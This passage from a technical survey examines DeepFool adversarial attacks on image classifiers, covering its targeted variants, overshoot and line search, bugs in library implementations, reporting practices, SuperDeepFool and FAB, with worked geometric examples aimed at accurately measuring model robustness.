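### Targeted versions

A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong label, such as a specific person's name from a face recognition system. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) state in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that DeepFool cannot do this. That is true of the published algorithm because it solves for the shortest change to any other label. Line 4 of the algorithm picks the class, and the loop stops at whatever new label appears.

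A targeted version of DeepFool fixes l to the target class t and continues until the predicted label is t. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) uses this version, with at most 30 iterations. Each step needs the gradient of only one logit difference, which a single backward pass can compute.

But the geometry of a targeted attack is harder, even for an affine classifier. An untargeted attack only has to leave a polyhedron through its nearest face, while a targeted attack has to enter the target's polyhedron, where the target's logit must exceed every other logit, not just that of c. The nearest point may lie on an edge or corner where several faces meet, and no single projection formula gives it.

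Suppose c has logit 5 and the target A has logit 3 + v, as before, but the third class is now D, with logit 2 − u + 2v. The targeted step from (0, 0) goes to (0, 2). There A and c both have logit 5, but D has logit 6, so the label is D. Since the gap between A and c is zero, the next step is also zero, and the attack stays at (0, 2). The nearest point of A's region is the corner (1, 2), where all three logits equal 5.

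*Generating Targeted Adversarial Attacks and Assessing their Effectiveness* (Gajjar, Hati and colleagues, 2022) presents two algorithms under the name Targeted DeepFool. According to *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023), the basic algorithm moves toward the boundary between the original class and the target until it succeeds or the perturbation reaches a preset limit. The recursive one restarts from the altered image when the basic one gets stuck. The example with D shows that the basic algorithm can fail even when the boundaries are flat, although Labib and colleagues attribute the failures to curved boundaries. Restarting would help in that example if the attack treated D as the new original class. The steps would then alternate between the A–D boundary and the A–c boundary, and every two steps would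 halve the distance to the corner.

Labib and colleagues' own version, Enhanced Targeted DeepFool, keeps the original class c as the reference and continues until the target's probability reaches a set minimum. It can continue past the boundary because the step formula uses the absolute value of the gap, so the step still points toward the target once the target is ahead of c. On an affine classifier, each of these steps doubles the target's lead.

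They tested it with randomly chosen targets, a minimum confidence of 95% and at most 100 iterations. On ImageNet, it reached the target for 97% of images with ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, in an average of 29 iterations. With a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, it succeeded on 89% and needed an average of 67 iterations. Mikołajczyk and colleagues found that untargeted DeepFool needed about two iterations on ResNet-50 with smaller images. Those two iterations take about 20 backward passes, at ten per iteration, so a targeted attack with one pass per iteration does not necessarily need less computation.

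In a separate ImageNet test, raising the confidence threshold from none to 90% also increased the average perturbation, from 1.44% to 2.03% of the maximum ℓ2 distance. Labib and colleagues call the additional perturbation negligible. It may be hard to see, but a 41% increase is large for a method meant to find the smallest change.

Their comparison with Targeted DeepFool on CIFAR-10 also needs care, because the 3.04% perturbation they contrast with the earlier method's 11% comes from GoogLeNet. On the type of network that Gajjar and colleagues used, the newer method's perturbation was 6.91%, which is still an improvement but a smaller one, and its success rate was 94% against 77%.

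A targeted attack can also be used for the original, untargeted purpose by running it once for each class and keeping the shortest successful perturbation. This avoids choosing a class from a single linearization. In the example where B levels off, the run aimed at A goes straight to (0, 2) and finds the minimum that ordinary DeepFool misses. The amount of computation again grows with the number of classes, and a run that gets stuck at a third class contributes nothing. *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes most existing targeted attacks as highly suboptimal. Its method estimates how much the input must change to move the network's internal representation of it, rather than simply raising the target's score.

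## Overshoot, stopping and the distance that gets reported

DeepFool's loop ends when the label changes, but each step is computed only to reach the decision boundary. On the two-pixel image, the first step lands exactly on the boundary, where the bright and dark logits are both 2. If the boundary is curved, the points can stay on the original side however many steps DeepFool takes. This happens when it starts from (1.2, 0.9), outside the ellipse in the earlier example.

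Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that their algorithm often converges to a point on the boundary in this way. To cross the boundary, they multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with the overshoot η set to 0.02. On the two-pixel image, this lengthens the perturbation from 0.14 to 0.1428 and gives dark a lead of 0.014.

Any successful perturbation has to be slightly longer than the distance to the boundary, because a point exactly on it is a tie. The excess can be as small as numerical precision allows, so a 2% margin is convenient but not necessary. It isn't always sufficient, either. After one step from (1.2, 0.9), the perturbation would have to grow by 4.8% to cross the ellipse, though 2% is enough after the second step. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the extra 2% as guaranteeing misclassification, which the first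 step contradicts.

### Two sources of excess length

The overshoot factor always adds 2% to the perturbation's length. The last step can add much more, because it may land well inside the other class. From (1, 0.5), inside the ellipse, DeepFool's single step went about 0.095 past the boundary. The overshoot then lengthened the perturbation by only 0.009, from 0.447 to 0.456, and was unnecessary because the label had already changed.

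The last step goes too far when f changes faster along the step than the linearization predicts. If f changes more slowly than predicted, the step falls short and DeepFool takes another, usually a much smaller one that can go only slightly too far.

The algorithms in the DeepFool paper return the sum of the steps without the overshoot factor, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not state whether their published averages include it. The factor makes little difference to most of their comparisons. But DeepFool averages 0.023 and the penalized optimization 0.024 on the same CIFAR-10 network, and 2% of either figure is about half the difference, so DeepFool's lead here is too small to mean much.

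Perturbations that overshoot by much more can also affect training. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues doubled or tripled the length of DeepFool's perturbations before fine-tuning a network on them, the network became less robust than when they used the original lengths. They suggest that overly long perturbations can actually turn one digit into another, such as a 1 into a 7, which makes the training label wrong.

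### Shrinking the perturbation

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested how much longer DeepFool's perturbations are than they need to be, using a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the perturbations for 1,000 images by a hundred values of γ between 0 and 1 and recorded the fooling rate at each. If the perturbations end just across the boundary, shortening them even slightly should restore the original labels, so the fooling rate should drop sharply just below γ = 1.

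For DeepFool, the sharp drop came only near γ = 0.9. The overshoot alone would put it at 1/1.02, or about 0.98, so most of the excess apparently came from the last step. Perturbations from SuperDeepFool, which also corrects the direction, lost their effect much sooner as γ fell.

A line search finds γ for each image separately, usually by bisection. It starts with γ = 0, which leaves the label unchanged, and γ = 1, which changes it, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half of the interval where the label switches. Ten tests narrow γ to within about a thousandth, and each needs only a forward pass. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection may find a crossing other than the first, but the result is still an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance as long as the final point has a different label from the original image.

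Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the effect on one standard CIFAR-10 network and three adversarially trained ones:

| Model | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool | SuperDeepFool with line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarially trained 1 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Adversarially trained 2 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Adversarially trained 3 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

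Line search shortened DeepFool's distances by 15% to 19%, but SuperDeepFool's by no more than 0.05 on any model. It changed the results of four other minimum-norm attacks by at most 0.01. Two of these, FAB and Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), already end with a similar search.

Line search shortens DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%, which is well worth a few extra forward passes, and there seems to be little reason to publish DeepFool distances without it. However, it can't correct a perturbation's direction. On the standard network, DeepFool's perturbations were at least 0.10 too long, judging by SuperDeepFool's 0.09, and line search removed only 0.03 of that excess. On the third adversarially trained network, it removed 0.23 of an excess of at least 0.32.

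### Inside the loop or after it

Software libraries apply the overshoot at different points. CleverHans multiplies the total perturbation by the overshoot factor once, after the loop ends. MindArmour applies the factor at every iteration, before it checks the label (Huawei, *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.deep_fool*, 2019).

| Version | Where the factor applies | Default η | Iteration limit | Returned result |
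|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | After the loop | 0.02 | None printed | Perturbation without the factor |
| CleverHans | After the loop | 0.02 | 50 | Image with the factor, clipped |
| MindArmour (Huawei) | Inside the loop | 0.02 | 50 | Image with the factor, clipped if the user sets bounds |

A standalone Python version on GitHub, *deepfool.py*, has the same defaults of 0.02 and 50. Its documentation calls the overshoot a termination criterion, which makes sense only if the factor is applied inside the loop. The CleverHans documentation uses the same term, although its code applies the factor too late to affect when the loop ends. CleverHans instead helps the loop end by adding 0.00001 to every logit gap, so each step aims slightly past the linearized boundary.

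The placement also affects the distance. In MindArmour's loop, without clipping, the update amounts to

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (1 + η) rᵢ

so the last point passes the linearized boundary by only 2% of the last step. When the factor comes after the loop, it adds 2% of the entire perturbation. If a single step is enough, as it is from (1, 0.5), the two placements give the same result.

The three versions give different results from (1.2, 0.9), where the true distance to the ellipse is 0.0939. MindArmour's update crosses the boundary at the second iteration, with a perturbation of length 0.0939. The CleverHans update crosses at the third, and the final factor then lengthens the perturbation to 0.0958. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm as printed in the DeepFool paper would never return a perturbation from this point, because its loop would never end.

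The MindArmour code also contains two errors that matter much more than the placement. When the user sets bounds on the pixel values, the code multiplies the perturbation by the width of the range. This has no effect for pixels between 0 and 1, but it makes each step 255 times too long for pixels between 0 and 255. It would turn the two-pixel image completely black, which is about four times the correct distance from the original.

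The other error affects the ℓ∞ version, which divides by ‖w‖₁ twice. For the two-pixel image ‖w‖₁ is 7, so each step closes only about 15% of the remaining gap. After 50 iterations the image is still classified as bright, although the boundary is flat and one correct step would have reached it. The returned perturbation is just under the true distance of 0.1, so a reader could not tell from its size alone that the attack had failed.

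### Failed runs and misclassified images

A perturbation that does not change the label gives no upper bound on the distance to the boundary and may be shorter than that distance. If CleverHans started at (1.2, 0.9) and was limited to one iteration, it would return a perturbation of length 0.0914, although the boundary is 0.0939 away. Averaging such failures with the successes can make a model look less robust than it is.

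Neither CleverHans nor MindArmour returns a success flag with each image. CleverHans logs the number of successes, but counts them before the final multiplication and clipping. The user therefore has to run the classifier again on the returned images to check which attacks succeeded.

Leaving the failures out doesn't solve the problem, because attacks tend to fail on the images that are hardest to change. In one test by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, DeepFool fooled a robust MNIST network on 93.4% of images. A mean over those images describes only the easier part of the dataset. If the attack fails on less than half of the images, the median over all of them is still usable, because the failures can be counted as infinitely distant without affecting it.

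Implementations also differ in how they treat images that the classifier mislabels before any attack. CleverHans looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, as in the original definition. ARES returns a misclassified image unchanged, so its distance is zero. Wiyatno and colleagues also prefer to stop as soon as the predicted label differs from the true one, because perturbing a misclassified image might correct the mistake.

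MindArmour does neither if the user supplies true labels. Its loop initially treats every image as correctly classified, so it moves a misclassified image once before checking it. That step may take the image deeper into the wrong class, and its length is not a useful measurement.

The way misclassified images are counted can change the average distance much more than the overshoot does. GoogLeNet misclassified 31.3% of the ImageNet images in the DeepFool paper. If those images were as far from a boundary as the others, counting their distances as zero would lower the average by 31%.

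### How much the libraries differ in practice

*AttackBench* ran the original DeepFool code and the versions in Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox on the same five CIFAR-10 models. Its optimality score compares an attack's results with the smallest perturbations found by any tested attack, and a score of 100% means the attack matched them on every image. Under the ℓ2 norm, the original and Foolbox versions both scored 67.2% on the standard model, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version scored 47.9%. On one adversarially trained model, the original and Foolbox versions both scored 27.1%, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version scored 19.8%.

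On the standard model, the original code needed 4 forward and 24 backward passes through the network per image, and its success rate was 96%. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version needed 334 forward and 1,666 backward passes, which together reach the benchmark's limit of 2,000, and its success rate was only 78%. A loop that keeps approaching the boundary without crossing it would produce this pattern, but the benchmark's results do not establish that this was the cause.

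Two libraries with equal scores can return different distances. *AttackBench* records the best successful point that the attack submits to the classifier, even if the attack returns a different one. It would therefore not include a 2% extension applied after the last forward pass. This is a sensible way to rank search methods, but a user who measures the returned image gets the longer distance.

Other attacks have this problem too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that the score of APGD, one of the improved versions of PGD in AutoAttack, fell from 90.9% to 26% on CIFAR-10 when they switched libraries. They trace such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss, and advise users to check an implementation before relying on it.

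### What to report with a distance

A single paper can contain two different DeepFool distances for what looks like the same setting. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give 0.19 for a standard Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 in their line-search experiment, and a median of 0.26 for the same type of standard network in their comparison of attacks. They do not explain the difference, which is larger than the effect of the line search on that network.

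Evaluators should apply a line search to every successful perturbation and measure the distance from the original image to the final, clipped one. The line search removes both the overshoot and the excess from the last step, so the choice of library matters much less. Evaluators should then check that the classifier still gives a changed label to the exact image whose distance they average, at the numerical precision used in the evaluation.

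The report should also state the norm, the pixel scale, the fooling rate, and whether the figure is a mean, a median or the ratio ρ. It should explain how the average treats failed attacks and images the model already misclassifies. Reproducing the result also requires the library version, the iteration limit, the number of candidate classes, and the value and placement of η, because these settings can change which boundary point the attack finds, and a line search can't reverse that change.

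## SuperDeepFool: correcting the direction of the perturbation

SuperDeepFool adds a step that changes the direction of a DeepFool perturbation, whereas a line search can only shorten it. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli first presented the attack in *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), an early version of their *SuperDeepFool* paper, and based it on two conditions that a minimal perturbation must meet.

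### Two conditions for a minimal perturbation

Let r be the minimal ℓ2 perturbation of an image x₀, for a two-class classifier with a smooth boundary f = 0. Then r ends on the boundary and is perpendicular to it there:

f(x₀ + r) = 0

r = λ ∇f(x₀ + r) for some number λ

If r ended past the boundary, a shorter perturbation in the same direction would reach the boundary. If r met the boundary at a slant, part of r would run along the boundary, and moving the endpoint back along that part would bring it closer to x₀.

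DeepFool aims only at the first condition, since its step formula does not contain x₀.

### The projection step

Suppose DeepFool has reached the point x₀ + r, and let w be the gradient of f there. SuperDeepFool replaces the boundary with the hyperplane through x₀ + r that is perpendicular to w, then looks for the shortest way from x₀ to that hyperplane. A perturbation s ends on the hyperplane if w·s = w·r. As with a linear classifier, the shortest such s is parallel to w:

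s = (w·r / ‖w‖²) w

The new perturbation is the component of r along w. The discarded part is parallel to the hyperplane, so it adds length without bringing the point closer to the hyperplane. If θ is the angle between r and w, the new perturbation is |cos θ| times as long as r.

In the ellipse example, DeepFool went from (1, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.9), so r = (0.2, 0.4). The gradient at (1.2, 0.9) is (2.4, 7.2), which gives w·r = 3.36 and ‖w‖² = 57.6. The projection turns r into (0.14, 0.42). Its length only falls from 0.447 to 0.443, because the hyperplane passes through DeepFool's landing point, which is well outside the ellipse. But a line search along the new direction gives a distance of 0.350, compared with 0.353 along the old one. The new distance matches the true distance to at least five decimal places.

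### Repeating the projection

The gradient at the new endpoint usually differs a little from w, so one projection does not make the perturbation exactly perpendicular. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore study what happens when the projection is the only step and it repeats:

rᵢ₊₁ = (rᵢ·∇f(x₀ + rᵢ) / ‖∇f(x₀ + rᵢ)‖²) ∇f(x₀ + rᵢ)

According to Proposition 2 of the SuperDeepFool paper, the perturbations rᵢ either converge to one that is aligned with the gradient at its endpoint or shrink to zero. The proof uses the fact that each projection multiplies the length by cos θᵢ, where θᵢ is the acute angle between rᵢ and the gradient. If the angles do not tend to zero, infinitely many of them exceed some fixed angle φ > 0, so the length is multiplied infinitely often by a factor below cos φ < 1 and goes to zero. If the angles do tend to zero, the perturbations become aligned with the gradient.

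The proof does not quite establish the proposition. Angles that shrink as slowly as 1/i can add up to an infinite rotation, so the perturbation could keep turning without settling on one direction.

The constants from the convergence argument for DeepFool's own step fix this for short perturbations. If the gradient is β-Lipschitz and its norm is at least ζ, then

sin θᵢ₊₁ ≤ (β‖rᵢ‖ / ζ) sin θᵢ

because a projection moves the endpoint by ‖rᵢ‖ sin θᵢ, and the gradient can change by at most β times that distance. When r₀ is shorter than ζ/β and not perpendicular to the gradient at its endpoint, the angles shrink at least geometrically. The perturbations then converge, and the limit is not zero.

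Aligning the perturbation with the gradient does not by itself put its endpoint on the boundary. Repeated projection from (1.2, 0.9) leads to a point near (1.129, 0.923), where the perturbation is perpendicular to the level set of f but ends about 0.09 outside the ellipse.

Satisfying both conditions does not guarantee a minimal perturbation. In the earlier example that starts from (1, 0), DeepFool's perturbation already points along the gradient, so the projection leaves it unchanged and misses the closer boundary points on either side. SuperDeepFool can turn a perturbation toward a nearby perpendicular one, but it cannot detect a shorter perpendicular one elsewhere.

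### The SDF(m, n) family

SuperDeepFool alternates between DeepFool steps, which move the endpoint to the boundary, and projections, which correct the direction of the perturbation. The version called SDF(m, n) repeats rounds of m DeepFool steps followed by n projections until the label has changed at the end of a round.

The preferred version is SDF(∞, 1), usually called SDF. It repeats DeepFool steps until the label changes, then projects once. If the projected point is back in the original class, it starts another round from there. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues observed that the attack usually needs no more than five or six iterations.

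The binary algorithm printed in *Revisiting DeepFool* subtracts |f| times the gradient, which is correct only if f is positive at the start. From (1, 0.5), where f = −2, it would move to (0.8, 0.1), away from the boundary.

With many classes, each round of SDF has three parts:

1. Run ordinary multi-class DeepFool from the current point until the label changes. Call the result x̃ and its label k.
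2. Compute w = ∇fₖ(x̃) − ∇f_c(x̃), where c is the original label.
3. Project x̃ − x₀ onto w and add the result to x₀.

The class that DeepFool reaches therefore determines which boundary the projection uses. The projection can remove a detour, as in the earlier example where the logit of B levels off. DeepFool's total perturbation there was (1, 2). The gradient difference between A and c is (0, 1), so the projection removes the movement toward B and leaves (0, 2), which is the minimal perturbation.

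The multi-class version of SDF(1, 1) needs a correction as printed, because it takes k from the label of x̃, which may still be c after a single DeepFool step. In that case k = c, so w is zero and the projection divides by zero. Setting k to the class that DeepFool was aiming for would avoid this.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 networks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked whether the projection works as intended by measuring the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint, where 1 means perfect alignment. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested LeNet (a small network from the 1990s), ResNet-18, and the much larger Wide ResNet-28-10 (WRN-28-10). They compared distances on a different small network with four convolutional layers.

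| Attack | Cosine, LeNet | Cosine, ResNet-18 | Cosine, WRN-28-10 | Median ℓ2 distance, small network | Gradients, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 14 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 22 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 26 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 30 |
| SDF(∞, 1) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 32 |

On LeNet, DeepFool's perturbations were already fairly well aligned, so SDF had little to correct. On ResNet-18, DeepFool's cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees from the normal, so its perturbations ran almost parallel to the local boundary. SDF reduced the angle to about 44 degrees, a large improvement, but its perturbations were still far from perpendicular to the boundary, so even shorter ones may exist.

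A low cosine does not directly measure how much longer than necessary a perturbation is. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) shows that, for a flat boundary, the distance along a direction equals the minimal distance divided by the cosine between that direction and the normal. By this formula, a cosine of 0.21 would make DeepFool's perturbations on WRN-28-10 nearly five times the minimal length, but after a line search, DeepFool's distance on a standard network of this type was less than twice SDF's.

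The boundary is probably not flat over these distances, so the gradient at one endpoint gives little information about the whole route. The endpoint can also lie past the boundary, where the gradient may point in a different direction. In a separate ResNet-18 experiment, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shortened DeepFool's perturbations to end on the boundary before measuring the cosines, and many were still far from 1. It seems safe to conclude that DeepFool's direction is often wrong on larger networks, but the cosine is a poor measure of how much longer this makes the perturbation.

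On the small network, SDF's median distance was a third shorter than DeepFool's, but SDF needed a little over twice as many gradient computations. The differences between neighboring settings are less certain because the distances have only two decimals and no error bars.

### Why one late projection works best

SDF(1, 3) used more gradients than SDF(1, 1) and found longer perturbations, so extra projections can make the result worse. Each projection aligns the perturbation with the gradient at its endpoint and shortens it, which can pull the endpoint back from the boundary. If the endpoint is still far from the boundary, this gradient may be the wrong one to align with.

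Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' Proposition 3, which they take from earlier work, supports projecting late. If the gradient is continuous and does not vanish near the boundary, then for any positive angle there is a distance from the boundary within which the gradient differs by less than that angle from the normal at the closest boundary point. Given the constants β and ζ, the sine of the angle between the gradient and this normal is at most βh/ζ at a distance h from the boundary.

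In the ellipse example, the normal at the boundary point nearest to (1, 0.5) differs by about 8 degrees from the gradient at (1, 0.5), but by only 0.03 degrees from the gradient at DeepFool's landing point, (1.2, 0.9). Such close agreement is unusual and partly luck, because Proposition 3 concerns the boundary point closest to the *current* point, which may not be the one closest to x₀.

The SuperDeepFool paper also gives a geometric reason for SDF(∞, 1). Each round finds a boundary point, replaces the boundary with a hyperplane there, and solves the problem exactly for that hyperplane. The paper justifies the approximation with earlier measurements, which found that the boundaries of image classifiers have a small mean curvature near the data.

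### No guarantee for the combined loop

Proposition 1 covers the DeepFool steps and Proposition 2 covers the projections, but neither covers a loop that alternates between steps and projections. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues list this as a limitation. Such a loop is difficult to analyze because a projection can move the endpoint off the boundary, and the DeepFool steps that bring it back can tilt the perturbation again.

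When the starting point is outside the ellipse, the projections can improve DeepFool's result or make it worse. Suppose each round continues the DeepFool steps until the point is essentially on the boundary. The first round is then just DeepFool. From (2, 1), the first three rounds reach boundary points at distances of 0.566, 0.559 and 0.558, and the true distance is 0.558. From (5, 0.5), the distances are 3.039, 3.116 and 3.086, and the true distance is 3.036, so DeepFool alone gives the best of the three results.

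The difference comes from the boundary's radius of curvature, which is the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary at a given point. Near the closest boundary point, each round multiplies the sideways error by roughly the distance from x₀ divided by this radius. From (2, 1) the ratio is about 0.4, so the error shrinks. From (5, 0.5) it is about 6, because the tip of the ellipse bends sharply, and the endpoint swings from one side of the closest point to the other. SDF can therefore fail when the other class occupies a small, sharply curved region that is far away relative to its size.

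In exact arithmetic, the loop would never stop from these two points, because every projected point remains outside the ellipse. An iteration limit and a small overshoot make it stop. Keeping the shortest successful perturbation from any round, rather than the last one, would protect against the swinging with little extra computation.

### Other norms, chosen targets and masked gradients

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the minimal perturbation is generally not perpendicular to the boundary, so the projection takes the form of the ℓ∞ step:

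s = (w·r / ‖w‖₁) sign(w)

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested this version on two robust CIFAR-10 networks. The median ℓ∞ distance was 0.031 for DeepFool and 0.019 for SDF on the first network, and 0.043 and 0.027 on the second. The first network's medians are about 8/255 and 5/255, so DeepFool's distances would suggest that this network resists perturbations on about half of the images at the customary limit of 8/255, which is clearly too optimistic. SDF fooled both networks on every image, while DeepFool missed about 3%, but SDF needed between a third and a half more gradients.

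A targeted version of SuperDeepFool runs targeted DeepFool and always projects onto the gradient difference between the target class and the original class. On a standard WRN-28-10, it reached the target for 98.2% of images, with a median distance of 0.22, compared with 100% and 0.11 for the untargeted attack. The authors do not know why the targeted version sometimes fails.

Corners are one plausible reason. In the earlier example with target A and a third class D, the nearest point of A's region is (1, 2), where the boundaries of three classes meet. Projecting the perturbation that reaches it onto the gradient difference between A and c gives (0, 2), which the classifier labels D. The projection makes a correct perturbation wrong here because the minimal perturbation is not perpendicular to any single boundary.

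Gradient masking affects SDF as it does other gradient-based attacks, and the projection adds another weakness. If a defense makes the gradient at the endpoint essentially random, its cosine with r is typically around 0.02 in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. A single projection would then shrink the perturbation to about 2% of its length and point it in a random direction. The SuperDeepFool paper recommends adapting the attack to the defense, but concedes that geometric attacks have no standard way to do this, unlike attacks such as PGD, where the user can change the loss.

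### Changing the step instead

Other recent modifications keep DeepFool's view of the problem and change the length of its steps. Mikołajczyk and colleagues tested four of them in 2025:

- **Momentum** adds β times the previous step to the current one. (This β is unrelated to the Lipschitz constant.)
- **qAdam** adds a term borrowed from Adam, a common optimizer for training networks, which uses running averages of the gradient and its square.
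- **Step scaling** divides each step by a factor γ, which can be constant or grow from one iteration to the next.
- **postMin** is a refinement stage that runs after the label has changed. It moves the point back by half of the last step, then forward or back by a quarter, an eighth and so on, depending on the current label.

They ran these on standard ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50, using two reduced versions of ImageNet. DeepFool's average ratio ρ on ResNet-50 with Tiny ImageNet was 0.000006, about 300 times lower than the 2015 estimate for GoogLeNet. They do not explain the difference. The table therefore gives perturbation sizes relative to the original algorithm without refinement.

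| Variant (ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet) | Time | Mean size | Time with postMin | Mean size with postMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeepFool | 129 ms | 100% | 339 ms | 77% |
| Constant scaling, γ = 1.3 | 151 ms | 87% | 360 ms | 71% |
| Growing scaling, γ = 3/4 + i/8 | 136 ms | 117% | 347 ms | 84% |
| Momentum, β = 0.3 | 121 ms | 113% | 325 ms | 85% |
| qAdam | 101 ms | 471% | 308 ms | 200% |

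Momentum and qAdam saved time but lengthened the perturbations. In the first iteration, qAdam's extra term changes every pixel by the same fixed amount, however small that pixel's gradient is. This adds a lot of ℓ2 length for little progress toward the boundary. With VGG-19, another convolutional network, qAdam's perturbations were only 6% longer than DeepFool's, so the increase depends strongly on the setting.

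Shorter steps helped, partly because they overshoot less, which postMin also achieves. But even after postMin was applied to both, the perturbations with γ = 1.3 were 8% shorter than the original ones, so the additional gradients also seem to have led to a somewhat better path. On the larger images of Mini-ImageNet, γ = 1.3 reduced the mean size by only 7% and took 52% longer.

The refinement stage is essentially a line search along the last step instead of the whole perturbation. If DeepFool needs only one step, the two searches are the same. The refinement stage performs 39 halvings, which locate the boundary to within about two trillionths of the last step. Ten halvings would be precise enough and should avoid most of the extra time. The printed loop does not check the label after its final move, so the returned point may lie just on the wrong side of the boundary.

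SDF's projection compares the total perturbation with the boundary's normal, but none of the four changes does this. Mikołajczyk and colleagues cite SuperDeepFool but do not test it, so their results do not show whether shorter steps would still help once the direction is corrected.

*You Only Attack Once* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) changes how DeepFool chooses the target class. The attack moves the input toward the class whose gradient differs most from that of the original class, and is designed to succeed in a single step. They report a success rate about 70% higher than DeepFool's when both attacks are limited to one iteration.

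Choosing the class with the largest gradient difference ignores how far behind each class is, so it is not a better way to find a minimal perturbation. Suppose class A is 2 logits behind c with a gradient difference of norm 1, and another class is 20 behind with a gradient difference of norm 4. Their boundaries are 2 and 5 units away, but the rule chooses the farther one. A longer step is also more likely to cross some boundary by accident, which may account for part of the higher success rate. It is also unclear whether the rule saves computation, since the attack has to compute the gradients of all the candidate classes to find the largest difference.

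Two papers from 2025 adapted DeepFool to attack detectors of malicious messages in car networks. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari and colleagues (2025) attacked a detector that has no class logits. It reconstructs the traffic and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. They used the error minus the threshold as f, which puts the boundary at zero, and applied the overshoot at every step. They changed only the packets that the attacker injects. This can prevent convergence, so they tried several overshoot sizes.

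*SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) adds the accumulated perturbation at each iteration to speed up the attack and multiplies the steps by a scaling factor to keep them from growing too large. It also clips the gradient, on the grounds that very large gradients in recurrent networks produce very large steps. In DeepFool's formula, however, a very large gradient gives a short step, and clipping the gradient makes the step longer.

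In 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from seven minimum-norm attacks, none of which was DeepFool or SDF. One of the seven, a minimum-norm version of APGD, sets its initial search radius using DeepFool's formula for a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary.

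## Other attacks that use the tangent plane

Several later attacks keep DeepFool's linearized boundary but change the point they project onto it, the norm they minimize, or how they find the hyperplane.

### FAB: a pull back toward the original image

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, kept DeepFool's linearization and its rule for choosing the nearest class. Their attack, FAB, replaces the projection with one that respects the pixel limits:

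minimize ‖z − x‖ₚ subject to w·z + b = 0 and 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1

In the ℓ2 norm, the solution moves each pixel in proportion to its entry in w. A pixel that reaches its limit stops there, and the others keep moving. Sorting the pixels by when they reach their limits gives the exact solution quickly. In the earlier example with a gap of 5 and w = (3, −4), this method finds the perturbation (0.5, −0.875) in one step, whereas DeepFool with clipping needs several. If no valid image lies on the hyperplane, FAB moves to the corner of the pixel range closest to the hyperplane.

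The second change addresses DeepFool's tendency to forget where it started. FAB projects both the current point xᵢ and the original image x₀ onto the same hyperplane and mixes the results:

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α) P(xᵢ) + α P(x₀)

Here P is the projection onto the hyperplane found at xᵢ. The weight α is dᵢ/(dᵢ + d₀), where dᵢ and d₀ are the distances from xᵢ and x₀ to the hyperplane, with a cap that is 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. FAB also lengthens both steps by an overshoot, which is 5% on these datasets.

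When xᵢ is on the boundary, SuperDeepFool's projection would reach P(x₀) (under ℓ2, without pixel limits). SuperDeepFool goes all the way there, while FAB goes at most a tenth of the way. FAB's shorter steps are slower, but they protect against the swinging on the ellipse from (5, 0.5), where each full projection reversed the sideways error and made it about six times larger. With α = 0.1, the error after a step would be roughly 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 of its previous size.

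FAB also continues after changing the label. It saves the point if it is the closest adversarial example so far, moves 10% of the way back to the original image, and starts the next iteration there. From (1, 0.5) on the ellipse, ignoring the overshoot, the first iteration is DeepFool's step to (1.2, 0.9), and the move back leads to (1.18, 0.86). At that point P(x₀) is (1.114, 0.832), very close to the boundary point nearest the original, (1.111, 0.832). But the cap on α lets FAB move only to (1.159, 0.816), and then to (1.152, 0.818) in the next iteration.

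At the end, FAB runs a short search between the original image and the best point x_out. Let g be the logit of the new class minus that of the original class. Each search step assumes that g changes linearly along the line:

x_new = x_out − g(x_out) / (g(x_out) − g(x₀)) · (x_out − x₀)

The new point then replaces whichever end has the same label, and three steps are enough in practice. (The printed formula has a plus sign in the denominator, which would send the point (1.2, 0.9) farther from the original.)

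Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, but the backward pass must compute the gradients of all the logits. For datasets with many classes, they therefore offer a version that targets one class at a time and needs only one gradient difference. Random restarts, which begin at half the best distance found so far, improve the results, but computation grows in proportion to the number of restarts.

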